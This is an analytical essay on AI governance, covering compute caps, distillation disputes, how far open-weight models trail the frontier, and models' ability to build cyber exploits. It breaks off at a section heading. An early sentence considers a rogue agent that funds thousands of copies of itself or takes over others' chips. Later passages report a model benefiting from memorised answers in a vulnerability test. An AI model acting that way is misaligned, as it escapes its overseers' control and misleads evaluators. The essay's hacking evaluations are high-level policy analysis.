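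How much protection high running costs provide depends on the harm. Scher argues that running costs hardly matter for catastrophic risk, and cites a study in which language models produced working software exploits for about $24 each. An attacker who needs only one exploit or one set of instructions will pay that. A commenter on Scher's post replies that models are still far from being able to cause a catastrophe that cheaply, and that running costs do matter for the hardest tasks models can currently do.

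Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, compared what agents cost with what people would charge for the same work. When agents succeeded, longer tasks did not cost more relative to human labour, and the length of task agents could complete grew as fast with a spending limit as without one. Redwood points out that agents fail at most long tasks and probably succeed at the cheap ones. Even so, the finding suggests that an attacker who can afford human hackers could also afford agents for the tasks agents can complete.

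Running costs are a more serious obstacle for a rogue agent trying to operate thousands of copies of itself. Even if it could download its weights for free, it would have to earn or steal enough money to pay for all the copies, or take over other people's chips.

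## Whether capping the frontier also caps those behind it

The main reason to hope that capping a few leading companies would also restrain everyone else is that nobody can copy, steal or download a model that doesn't exist. If frontier developers never build a system above the danger threshold, trailing actors would have to cross it on their own, usually with less money and fewer researchers.

It is reasonable to hope that capping the frontier will also cap those behind it if the cap limits capability, is set below the danger threshold, and can be enforced. But most plans cap training compute instead, so leaders who obey the cap still move towards the threshold as methods improve.

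### How long a compute cap lasts

Suppose a cap limits compute to a hundredth of the effective compute needed to reach the danger threshold. If methods improve threefold a year, the capped leaders reach the threshold after ln 100 / ln 3 years, or about 4.2 years, while staying under the cap. An actor with 1% of their compute needs another hundredfold gain, so it reaches the threshold about 4.2 years after them. The table shows how much these times depend on the rate of progress.

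| Yearly gain from better methods | Years until capped leaders reach the threshold | Years until an actor with 1% of their compute does |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5× | 11.4 | 22.7 |
| 3× | 4.2 | 8.4 |
| 10× | 2.0 | 4.0 |

At any given rate of progress, the cap does not slow the follower. Without a cap, the leaders might increase their training compute fourfold a year, so their effective compute would grow twelvefold a year and they would reach the threshold after about 1.9 years. The follower, which relies on its own chips and on methods that everyone shares, would take 8.4 years with or without the cap. The cap therefore delays only the leaders, by 2.3 years, and shortens the diffusion lag from 6.5 years to 4.2.

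Cheaper chips shorten the lag further because they help only the follower, since the leaders already use all the operations the cap allows. If computing power per dollar doubles every two years, a follower with a constant budget reaches the threshold after 6.4 years, 2.2 years behind the capped leaders.

A cap on the leaders holds back the followers only if it also slows something the followers depend on. The most important candidate is progress in methods. If the cap cut that progress from threefold to 1.5-fold a year, the follower would need 22.7 years instead of 8.4.

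### Whether methods keep improving under a cap

If the most valuable methods help only in large training runs, as the evidence on the transformer suggested, a cap could slow progress for everyone.

Josephson's team tested this with small models in *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025). They trained versions of GPT-2 with about 50 million and 110 million parameters, and added different methods to each. They then measured how many training steps each version needed to match the final loss of an unmodified model. Loss measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. A method that halves the number of steps has a gain of 2, and one with a gain below 1 makes training less efficient.

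| Method | Expected to need large runs? | Gain at 50 million parameters | Gain at 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer normalisation | No | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary position embeddings | No | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| Both of these plus FlashAttention | No | 3.48 | 1.80 |
| Multi-query attention | Yes | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention | Yes | 0.52 | 0.96 |

Sanderson and colleagues conclude that restrictions on hardware would slow progress but not stop it. This is plausible, but their experiments support it only weakly. The combined gain from methods that should work at any size fell by about half when the model roughly doubled. The methods that should need large runs went from harmful to roughly neutral, so the team never saw them help. The table is also slightly inconsistent with the paper's other results. In the larger model, both methods that should need large runs reached a lower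 loss than the unmodified version, which by the paper's definition should give a gain of at least 1.

The study takes its large gains, such as the transformer's, from other researchers' publications. Josephson estimates that methods that need a lot of computation account for perhaps 99% of the cumulative gain so far. He therefore expects hardware controls to make the biggest advances harder to find and test.

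The researcher Tom Davidson objects that people can extrapolate from small experiments, and that progress in methods hasn't slowed even though frontier-scale runs are rare. Josephson replies that a "small" experiment at a leading company now uses dozens or hundreds of H100 chips, enough to reveal many of these methods.

This reply explains why large companies keep an advantage, but it also weakens the case for a cap. At the speed assumed earlier for Scher and colleagues' draft treaty, 160 H100s perform about 10^23 operations in a week, a ten-thousandth of Aguirre's cap. Leaders barred from using their chips for one enormous run could use them for thousands of experiments instead, and might even find better methods sooner. Scher and colleagues avoid this problem by requiring approval for runs of 10^23 operations and banning the research itself.

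The best evidence that a cap would slow progress comes from Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), who tried in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* to account for an earlier estimate that language models became 22,000 times more efficient to train between 2012 and 2023. The improvements they tested on small models gave less than a tenfold gain in total. Their full reconstruction, which extrapolates to the larger training runs of 2023, gives a 3,360-fold gain. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of that gain comes from two changes whose benefits depend on the size of the training run. These are the switch from an older design, the LSTM, to the transformer, and a better balance between the size of a model and the amount of text it learns from.

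For a run of only 10^16 operations, Gundlach and colleagues think the gain from better methods could have been as low as 20-fold, less than the 32-fold that Moore's law would give over ten years. They conclude that limits on compute, including legal ones, may substantially slow progress in methods. Developers would have fewer chances to use methods that need large runs, and might overlook them because they can look unimpressive in small tests.

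The study extrapolates far beyond its experiments. Its largest model had 29 million parameters, but its 2023 figure assumes runs of about 10^22 operations. It also covers methods only up to 2023, so it leaves out most of the work on models that reason at length before they answer.

A cap also wouldn't remove the gains available at the capped size. Gundlach and colleagues estimate the transformer's advantage at about 77-fold for the training runs of 2017 and about 350-fold for those of 2023, though the two figures are for slightly different versions of the design. Freezing training runs at their 2017 size would have prevented the increase to 350-fold, but developers would still have had the 77-fold gain. Similarly, leaders under a cap of 10^25 or 10^27 operations could use any new method that works at that size.

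*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) describes the two extremes with simple formulas. Researchers usually assume that capability is *A* × *T*, where *A* is the quality of the methods and *T* the training compute, so a hundredfold improvement in methods raises capability a hundredfold. If instead every method needs enough compute to be useful, capability might be min(*A*, *T*) × *T*. With *T* fixed at 10, raising *A* from 5 to 10 then doubles capability from 50 to 100, but raising it from 10 to 1,000 adds nothing. In that case, capped leaders might never reach the danger threshold.

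Cunningham and colleagues say that the study by Gundlach's team conclusively refutes the first formula, but that claim seems too strong for experiments on such small models. They also suggest that so many methods need large runs partly because researchers may have looked for such methods, expecting to have more compute every year. A lasting limit would give researchers a reason to look for methods that suit smaller runs, as academic laboratories already do to some extent. If they did, the cap would slow progress at first but later direct research towards the methods that help trailing actors most.

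Capped models could also do some of this research themselves. Cunningham and colleagues calculate when AI systems could speed up AI progress without any growth in human labour or training compute, which is roughly the situation under a cap. For that to happen, they find, each additional point on Epoch AI's capabilities index would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive. They roughly estimate that each point has raised productivity by 9% since coding agents appeared, but they see signs that this figure has been rising. A cap adopted now would therefore probably prevent that kind of acceleration for a while, but it might not if governments waited until the leaders' models were much better researchers.

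A compute cap would probably slow progress in methods somewhat, but no study shows that it would halve the rate. The largest training runs have kept growing so far, so nobody has been able to observe what happens when they stop.

### What followers take from leaders

Followers learn general methods from leaders, but like the physicists at Livermore, they also know that a result is possible before they start. A cap on capability would remove that knowledge for anything above the cap. A follower wouldn't know whether a dangerous skill was within reach, or which of several expensive approaches would lead to it, and investors might be less willing to fund the attempt. This could matter a lot, but it is very hard to quantify.

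Losing the leaders' published methods would hurt followers less than it would have in 2019, because the leaders now publish so little. Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026) accept in *Two AI Metrics Diverged* that secrecy could slow small developers substantially, but they point out that these developers still catch up in the long run on many measures unless shared progress stops altogether. Followers also develop methods of their own, as DeepSeek did for V3, and a cap on American companies wouldn't have stopped that work.

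The leaders' spending on chips helps followers too, because it pays for factories and new designs. A cap might therefore slow the fall in the price of computation. The effect is probably modest, since leaders would still buy chips to run models for their customers.

Followers depend on leaders most directly through distillation, or training a model on a stronger one's outputs. If every leader stays below the danger threshold, followers have no model from which to distill skills above that threshold. How much this would hold followers back depends on how much of their progress comes from distillation, a question American and Chinese companies have disputed throughout 2026.

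### The dispute over distillation

In February, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot AI, of creating over 24,000 fraudulent accounts and training their models on more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Liu (2026), in *Are China's 'AI tigers' cheating?*, also reports that OpenAI sent a memo to a US House committee that month, attributing DeepSeek's rapid advances to efforts to "free-ride" on American companies' work.

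In June, Anthropic accused operators affiliated with Alibaba of what it called the largest known distillation attack on the company. Researchers at Graphistry tested the cybersecurity skills of Z.ai's open-weight model GLM-5.2 and suggested that it might be an illegal distillation of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Opus 4.8, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat*. Z.ai did not respond to Axios. On 30 September, OpenAI accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation, Ruberry (2026) reports in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*.

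If Anthropic's numbers are right, they are good evidence that the three companies used Claude's answers, but they don't show how much the companies gained. At 2,000 tokens per exchange, 16 million exchanges would total 32 billion tokens, split among three companies, whereas developers pretrain large models on trillions. But a worked solution from a strong model can be far more useful than an ordinary web page, so a small share of the data might still account for much of a model's skill.

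Anthropic claims only that the Chinese companies' advances depend "in significant part" on capabilities they extracted. It also has an interest in the matter, because these companies compete with it. It used the accusation to argue for export controls on chips, saying that extracting capabilities on this scale also requires advanced chips.

Chinese responses have mostly questioned the accusers' motives. Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, an article in the state-run Global Times, quote Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime. Tian describes distillation as a common industry technique and the accusations as an attempt to curb China's technological progress. He is right that the technique is common, since American companies distil their own models to make cheaper versions, but that doesn't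 rebut the charge about fraudulent accounts.

According to a White House memorandum of April 2026, models distilled without permission don't replicate the full performance of the original and only appear comparable on selected benchmarks. Lebovic (2026) tested this claim in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, using ten hacking scenarios based on vulnerabilities that Lebovic's team had found but not made public, so a model could not have memorised the answers. GLM 5.1, an earlier Z.ai model, did better than Claude Opus 4.6, from which Z.ai had allegedly distilled it. Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Plus also regularly beat Opus 4.6.

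Ten scenarios in one field are a small sample, and the newer American models Opus 4.7 and GPT 5.5 still beat GLM 5.1. Lebovic doesn't deny that distillation took place, and a company can distill a stronger model and then improve the result with its own training. But if a distilled model can surpass its teacher at hacking, capping the teacher does not firmly limit the student.

A cap on the leaders looks more effective if the accusers are right that trailing companies owe most of their progress to American models, because those companies would slow down sharply once the American models stopped improving. If they owe little to distillation, they would carry on much as before. The evidence suggests something in between, in which followers quickly close the remaining gap and then advance more slowly. They could also keep training on the outputs of the leaders' existing models for as long as those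 stayed on sale.

### Whether small developers catch up anyway

Three researchers at MIT argue that small developers will approach the leaders even if they copy nothing from them. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, compare a leader whose spending on training grows about 3.6-fold a year with a "meek" developer who always spends $1,000. Chips improve 1.4-fold a year and methods 2.8-fold, and both developers benefit equally. A model's loss *L* depends on its effective compute *C*:

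*L* = 1070 × *C*^(−0.155) + 1.7

No model can get its loss below 1.7, because some of what people write is unpredictable. Each tenfold increase in compute removes about 30% of the loss above that floor, so each further increase in the leader's spending lowers its loss by less. With these numbers, the gap in loss between the two developers peaks at about 0.20 after 3.3 years, then shrinks to 0.09 after ten years and 0.01 after twenty. By year ten, the leader is spending about 340,000 times as much as the meek developer.

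The assumption that the leader and those behind it benefit equally from better methods conflicts with evidence, some of it from the same three researchers, that the best methods need large training runs. Fogelson and colleagues, who include all three, reply that such methods work like faster growth in the leader's compute, and that in their mathematics the gap in loss still closes eventually. That may be true, but the gap could close much too late to matter for a policy, and they accept that frontier models may pull ahead in the short term.

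Using loss to measure capability is another weak point. Fogelson and colleagues prove that the gap between leader and follower disappears in the long run on any measure with a maximum, such as the share of test questions a model gets right. On measures without a maximum, the gap may persist or keep growing. For example, halving a model's error rate, say from 2% to 1%, takes roughly 90 times as much training compute. That barely changes a test score, but an agent that makes half as many errors per step can complete tasks about twice as long. Similarly, a cheap smartphone can beat the world chess champion, but a stronger program can still beat the smartphone.

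Loss also measures only how well a model predicts text people have already written. Gundlach and colleagues are unsure whether their argument holds for models that learn new skills from trial and error or from AI-generated data. In their data on real models, the best model in a low price range had nearly caught up with the best overall on a test called MMLU-Pro, but the gap seemed to stay constant or widen when they compared models by number of parameters. They call the data inconclusive.

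However, a small developer can reach a fixed danger threshold without matching the leaders. Fogelson and colleagues give the example of guiding a novice through key steps towards a biological or chemical weapon, where most of the harm may come simply from crossing the threshold. They treat the number of targets an attacker can hit and the ability to adapt to active defenders as potentially unlimited. Leaders could keep an advantage in these capabilities, as in the contests between attackers and defenders described earlier.

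Gundlach and colleagues also examined what happens if the leader's training runs grow more slowly or stop growing after five years, which is close to what a compute cap would do. The gap in loss hardly changed. This supports the view that capping only the leaders does little to restrain small developers, but only if methods keep improving at the same rate for everyone.

### When followers ignore the cap

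In the examples so far, the follower has stayed below the cap. But if a cap binds only those who agree to it, a follower who doesn't agree could overtake the leaders.

Suppose the follower again starts with 1% of the leaders' compute, but ignores the cap and increases its training compute fourfold a year. It passes the cap after 3.3 years. If methods improve threefold a year, it reaches the danger threshold after 3.7 years, about half a year before the compliant leaders. If the cap slows improvement in methods to 1.5-fold a year for everyone, the follower reaches the threshold after 5.1 years and the leaders after 11.4. A cap that works well on the companies that obey it could therefore leave a violator as the only company above the threshold for about six years.

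Overtaking is probably harder than catching up. Once a follower has passed the leaders, it has no stronger model to distil and must discover what works itself. Fourfold growth is also a lot to expect from a company that can't freely buy the best chips. But a real rival might start much closer to the leaders than 1%. Scher and colleagues thought a Chinese company could catch up within about six months if the United States paused alone.

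The first system above the threshold would then belong to a developer outside the agreement, whom nobody inspects. Governments that had complied would have no comparable model to use for studying the danger or testing their defences. If the developer published the weights, others could use the system too, despite the cap.

Export controls could keep outsiders short of chips while the leaders hold back. Fogelson and colleagues expect such controls to delay a rival rather than stop it when the relevant capability has a maximum and the rival still gets some benefit from better chips and methods. A coalition could also make its cap conditional, letting its own companies resume development if an outsider came close. That would protect their lead, but it would also let an outsider restart the race for everyone.

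Both approaches require the coalition to know how large outsiders' training runs are. This becomes harder every year because better methods shrink the runs that inspectors have to find.

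## How far open-weight models trail the frontier

The diffusion lag is easiest to measure for open-weight models, because their release dates are public and anyone can test them. Researchers score an open model on a set of tasks and count the months between the first date on which any closed model scored at least as high and the open model's release (yaroslavvb, 2026, *How far behind is open-source AI?*). When Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June 2026, it scored 51 on an index of difficult benchmarks. GPT-5.4 had reached that level 3.4 months earlier, so that was the lag, even though the best closed model, Claude Fable 5, already scored 60.

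The measured lag depends on which closed model counts as the match. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, for example, came out on April 20, 2026, and scored 151.6 on Epoch AI's capabilities index, slightly above GPT-5's 150.0 and slightly below Gemini 3 Pro's 153.5. The lag is more than eight months if counted from the release of GPT-5, but five months if counted from the release of Gemini 3 Pro.

### General capability

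In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. For each day from January 1 to May 28, its researchers took the open model with the highest score so far and found the latest date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. To account for uncertainty in the scores, they recalculated them many times from random resamples of the benchmark results. They counted an open model as having caught up with a closed one if it scored higher in at least 5% of the recalculations.

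This is a generous test, since a model that is probably worse can pass it. Requiring the open model to have the higher score raised the lag to six months. The gap in capability also suggests that four months is too low. On average, the best open model was 8 points behind, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, and that improvement took OpenAI eight and a half months.

Epoch AI's previous estimate, for January 2023 to October 2025, was an average gap of three months and about 7 points. The increase is small, and individual gaps vary widely. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* reports that an open model took more than a year to match GPT-4 on a benchmark called WeirdML. But DeepSeek-R1, the first really capable open reasoning model, came only four months after OpenAI's first reasoning model.

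The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) estimates a model's ability from which tasks it solves and how hard each task is. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found the model's overall capability similar to that of GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released six months before GLM-5.2. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reports that CAISI had earlier put another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, about eight months behind the US frontier.

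Z.ai rated GLM-5.2 more favorably, placing it between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 at coding, which would mean a lag of two months at most. But on a software test that CAISI had written and kept private, GLM-5.2 did significantly worse than Opus 4.6, which was already four months old.

### Hacking

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British AI Security Institute (AISI), measures the lag on hacking tasks in two ways. The first compares models on 70 short tasks, such as finding flaws in a program or breaking weak encryption. Eighteen of them need a technical background but little security experience, 25 suit someone with one to three years in the field, 19 suit someone with three to ten years, and eight need more than ten years. Each model got five attempts per task and up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt.

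At all four levels of difficulty, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, both released four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, released five months before it.

The second test was a simulated company network called "The Last Ones", with about 20 machines. An attacker who already has a foothold must complete 32 steps in sequence, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Each model made ten attempts, with up to 100 million tokens per attempt. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11, then stalled, and got about as far overall as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months old. V4-Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, a seven-month-old model that had not been at the frontier even when Anthropic released it. AISI's headline range of four to seven months therefore applies to the best open model, and others can be further behind.

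The open models were also cheaper to run. At the developers' advertised prices, a full attempt on the network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. On short tasks that both models in a pair solved every time, GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task compared with $15.17 for Opus 4.6, and V4-Pro cost $0.28 compared with $12.50 for Opus 4.5. AISI ran the open models through other providers, so the actual costs may have differed.

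AISI considers the network result weaker evidence than the short tasks because there are fewer simulated networks than tasks. AISI also can't tell whether a model stalls because it lacks the hacking skill for the next step or because it loses track of a long plan. The networks have no active defenders, and setting off an alarm has no consequences. CAISI independently found that GLM-5.2's hacking ability matched that of Opus 4.6, which offers some confirmation of the result on the 70 short tasks.

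### Kimi K3 and later models

The lag seemed to shrink suddenly when Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on July 16. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reports that the model beat Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in a test of building web interfaces. The article adds that American policymakers had taken comfort in estimates of a six-to-twelve-month lag. Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* describes a report by Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, who declared that China had caught up.

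A week later, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint test by the British and American institutes, made this look premature, at least for hacking. Kimi K3 reached step 17 of the simulated network on average. GLM-5.2 had reached step 11, and the most capable American models averaged 28.5. On a benchmark that asks models to turn known browser flaws into working attacks, Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. However, Kimi K3 never managed to run code of its choice on the target, which is the most serious outcome.

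UK AISI and CAISI did not convert these results into a lag in months, which is hard to do. Kimi K3 completed the whole network in one of ten attempts, while the two best closed models completed it in six and seven. The lag is shorter if an open model only has to succeed once than if it has to succeed reliably. One success in ten may be enough for an attacker who can try again for the price of a meal, though on a real network the failed attempts might alert the defenders.

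In *On Kimi K3*, thezvi estimates that Kimi K3's overall abilities were at least four months behind the frontier, and probably six.

Estimates for GLM-5.3, which Z.ai released in August, differ more. The US agency that CAISI belongs to put its hacking ability about four months behind leading American systems, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* used Epoch AI's index of hacking ability to estimate a lag of six to seven months. With a four-month lag, GLM-5.3 would match the leading systems of April, when Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 brought some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen. With a lag of six or seven months, it would match those of January or February, before the jumps. So the two estimates, though only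 two or three months apart, may disagree about whether an open model has caught up with a much more dangerous generation.

| Who measured | What | Open-weight model | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | General capability | Best available each day, January to May 2026 | 4, or 6 under a stricter test |
| CAISI | General capability | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8 |
| CAISI | General capability | GLM-5.2 | 6 |
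| CAISI | Hacking | GLM-5.2 | 4 |
| AISI | Hacking, short tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 |
| AISI | Hacking, simulated network | GLM-5.2 | Almost 7 |
| thezvi | Overall judgement | Kimi K3 | At least 4, probably 6 |
| CAISI | Hacking | GLM-5.3 | About 4 |
| Barry | Hacking | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 |

### Why the estimates disagree

Developers can train a model to do well on public benchmarks, which makes the lag look shorter than it is. Epoch AI mentions evidence that open models do relatively worse on private tests and suspects that such training is the reason. CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 fit that explanation. On SWE-bench Verified, a public set of software problems, GLM-5.2 scored 75% and GPT-5.5 scored 81%. On CAISI's private test, which asks models to rewrite programs in another language, GLM-5.2 scored 42% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%.

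Some of this difference may come from the difficulty of the tests, because models that all score high have little room to differ. In an extreme case, GLM-5.2 scored 98.6% on a set of competition mathematics problems and Opus 4.8 scored 97.1%. Taken literally, these scores would mean that GLM-5.2 had no lag.

Memorised answers can also distort scores. The security company Irregular examined runs in which GLM-5.3 found flaws that testers had planted in open-source code. In about 80% of them, code the model remembered from training had helped it, according to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026). Irregular has seen closed models do this too, so memorisation probably distorts the scores of both open and closed models more than the measured lag between them.

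Weak *elicitation* has the opposite effect. Elicitation means getting the best performance out of a model, for example with better prompts and tools or more tokens. AISI thinks it slightly underestimated the open models because it didn't tune its setup for them. When CAISI left out a prompt that Z.ai recommends for mathematics, GLM-5.2's scores fell by 5–10%. The co-founder of the security company Semgrep says in SC Media's *More Mythos-like models are coming* that good supporting software made more difference than the choice of model in the company's tests.

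The number of tokens a model can use also matters a lot. The research firm Lyptus measures hacking ability by how long a human would need to do the tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. According to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*, GPT-5.3 Codex's result rose from 3.1 hours to 10.5 hours when Lyptus allowed ten million tokens instead of two million. Since Lyptus finds that this task length has doubled every 5.7 months since 2024, the extra tokens were equivalent to about ten months of progress.

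Most tests give open and closed models the same number of tokens, but an attacker is more likely to have a fixed amount of money. At the prices AISI lists, one attempt with Opus 4.5 costs as much as about 70 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. The extra attempts don't help if the model gets stuck at the same step every time, but where success is partly luck, the lag should be shorter at equal cost than at equal tokens.

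Open-weight models tend to have a longer lag on longer tasks, as GLM-5.2 did in AISI's two tests, probably because small differences in error rates add up over many steps. Results from short tasks are therefore more relevant when a person uses a model for help with one part of an attack, and results from long tasks are more relevant when an agent works alone.

These measurements all start from the day a closed model is released or announced, but its developer has usually been using it for some time by then. If a company runs a model internally for three months before releasing it, and an open model matches it four months after the release, the diffusion lag is seven months. Epoch AI acknowledges that leading companies don't always release their strongest models, so its estimate probably understates the gap. The extra months give society time to prepare only if the company tells others what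 its model can do.

### What a lag in months leaves out

A four-month lag leaves a much larger capability gap when AI is improving quickly. If the length of task that models can complete doubles every *d* months, frontier models can complete tasks 2^(*L*/*d*) times as long as models that trail by *L* months can. With a doubling every four months, a four-month lag is a factor of two and a twelve-month lag is a factor of eight. The table compares that pace with the two doubling times that Lyptus measured for hacking, 5.7 months since 2024 and 9.8 months since 2019.

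| Lag | Doubling every 4 months | Every 5.7 months | Every 9.8 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 2.0× | 1.6× | 1.3× |
| 7 months | 3.4× | 2.3× | 1.6× |
| 12 months | 8.0× | 4.3× | 2.3× |
| 24 months | 64× | 19× | 5.5× |

Lyptus also found that open models trailed closed ones by about 5.7 months, which is the time it takes for the length of tasks models can complete to double. When the best closed models could complete three-hour tasks, open ones could complete tasks of about an hour and a half.

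The lag can therefore shrink in months while the capability gap grows. At the slowest pace in the table, a model ten months behind can do tasks half as long as the leader's, while at the fastest pace, a model only seven months behind can do tasks less than a third as long. thezvi makes this point about Kimi K3, writing that it is fewer months behind than earlier open models were, "but the months are denser now". AISI's finding that the lag fell from between six and ten months to between four and seven therefore doesn't show that attackers' models have come closer to defenders' models in ability.

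A larger capability gap between frontier and open-weight models helps defenders compete with attackers, provided the defenders use the newer model. But if models become dangerous at a fixed level of capability, only the number of months that open-weight models trail the frontier matters.

### Models that run on a home computer

The strongest open-weight models are far too large for an ordinary computer. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce. Even at half a byte per parameter, the model would need 1,400 gigabytes of memory, about as much as 44 top gaming graphics cards with 32 gigabytes each. Most people who want to use it have to rent chips or pay a company that hosts it.

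A capability can reach home computers only once somebody fits it into a much smaller model. *Open-weight models*, a list of Epoch AI's findings, includes an August 2025 estimate, its newest on this question, that models small enough for consumer graphics cards match the performance of frontier models "within a year or less". If that still holds and the best open models are four months behind, a capability takes at most another eight months to get from a rented server to a gaming computer.

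The figure is more than a year old, and the lag could have grown or shrunk since. Better training methods and distillation have improved small models. But frontier models have also improved quickly, and much of that improvement is in long tasks, where it may be harder for small models to catch up.

Most attackers can afford to rent chips, so the second delay affects whether they can be stopped from using a capability more than whether they can afford it. A government can require companies that rent out chips to check their customers and watch for suspicious use, but it can do little about a model running on someone's own offline computer.

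### A year or two to prepare

By most measurements, open-weight models trail the frontier by four to eight months. Plans to restrict AI often assume that trailing actors need one or two years to catch up. A government that planned for 18 months but had only six would probably find out only when somebody published the weights.

Anthropic also expected more time, predicting that other developers would take six to twelve months to build models like Mythos, according to SC Media. In September, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), written for Anthropic, reported that such models had already arrived. GLM-5.3 had come out only about four months after Mythos Preview.

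Some estimates of one or two years may still be reasonable because they describe a different situation. Scher and colleagues estimated that the next competitor would need perhaps a couple of years, but they assumed that both the United States and China had paused. The lags measured in 2026 are short because a few well-funded Chinese companies train models close to the frontier and then release the weights. If Z.ai, Moonshot, DeepSeek and Alibaba stopped publishing their strongest models, most trailing actors would have to train or steal their own, and a lag of one or two years would be much more plausible. A plan that restricts only American companies can't assume that these Chinese companies will stop.

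## Open-weight models and the ability to build cyber exploits

In April 2026, Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release because it was so good at turning software flaws into working attacks. Before the end of August, anyone could download GLM-5.3, a Chinese model that did this almost as often in one of Anthropic's own tests. This is the clearest case so far of a developer withholding a capability it considered dangerous and a trailing company then releasing it.

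### From a flaw to an attack

A hacker usually attacks a computer system in three steps. The first is to find a flaw, such as a place where a program can write data outside its own part of the memory. The second is to build an *exploit*, which is code that uses the flaw to make the program misbehave. A weak exploit only crashes the program, while a strong one lets the hacker run any code on the machine. The third is to get from that machine to whatever the hacker is after, such as patient records on a hospital's server.

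Models can be good at finding software flaws but bad at building exploits for them. SC Media reports that when the security company Semgrep tested models on finding a common type of web flaw, the open-weight GLM-5.2 scored 39% and the best Claude model scored 37%. Yet Semgrep's co-founder, Drew Dennison, said that no open-weight model was close to Mythos at building exploits.

The benchmark ExploitBench divides the second step into smaller ones. It uses 41 known flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. A model gets a description of each flaw and earns credit for up to 16 capabilities on the way to a full exploit, such as reading memory it shouldn't be able to read. To get credit for all 16, it must be able to run arbitrary code. Some testers report the average share of capabilities and others the share of attempts that end in a full exploit, and the two can differ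 a lot. Kimi K3's 32% in CAISI's test, for instance, was an average share and included no full exploit.

### Why Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on April 7. According to CSIS's *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, the model found and exploited previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser, and combined several flaws into a single exploit.

Opus 4.6, Anthropic's previous leading model, had found flaws in the Firefox browser's JavaScript engine but turned them into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits when Anthropic repeated the experiment. Since Opus 4.6 had already found the flaws, the improvement was entirely in building exploits.

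Anthropic therefore gave the model only to selected defenders, through a programme called Project Glasswing, so they could fix important software before attackers had anything similar.

Mythos became the first model to complete a whole attack on both of AISI's simulated networks, SC Media reports, including the 32-step network on which GLM-5.2 later stalled after step 11. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* credits this to a newer version of the model. On the second network, Cooling Tower, the newer version succeeded in three of ten attempts, while every other model had failed all ten. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 became the second model to complete one of the simulations, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. That must have been the 32-step network, since GPT-5.5 never completed Cooling Tower.

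AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview can exploit systems with weak security. It also thought more models with the same abilities were likely to follow.

Some security experts thought Anthropic was exaggerating Mythos's cyber capabilities. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?* mentions that Bruce Schneier, a well-known security researcher, called Anthropic's claims a marketing stunt. The main dispute was whether older models could do largely the same things.

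Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence in June and combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of which measure exploit building, into one index. On this index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of three to 13 months, and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Comparisons that had found the two models about equal used either results from an earlier, weaker version of Mythos Preview or tests on which both models were already close to the maximum score.

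The sceptics had a better case on finding flaws. Twenty-one organisations reported 142% more serious flaws than the 2025 baseline in April and 262% more in May, but the companies involved were also spending much more on searching, so older models might have found many of the same flaws. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms in curl, a heavily audited program that other AI tools had already searched. Epoch AI concludes that older models were already very good at finding flaws, and that Mythos Preview improved on them mostly by raising fewer false alarms and better judging which flaws were serious.

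Mythos Preview therefore marks a threshold in exploit building, but it is less clear that crossing it enables a catastrophe. Epoch AI expected that if such capabilities became widely available, people would have to fix flaws much faster to prevent a big increase in successful attacks, which is serious but well short of catastrophe.

### The release of GLM-5.3

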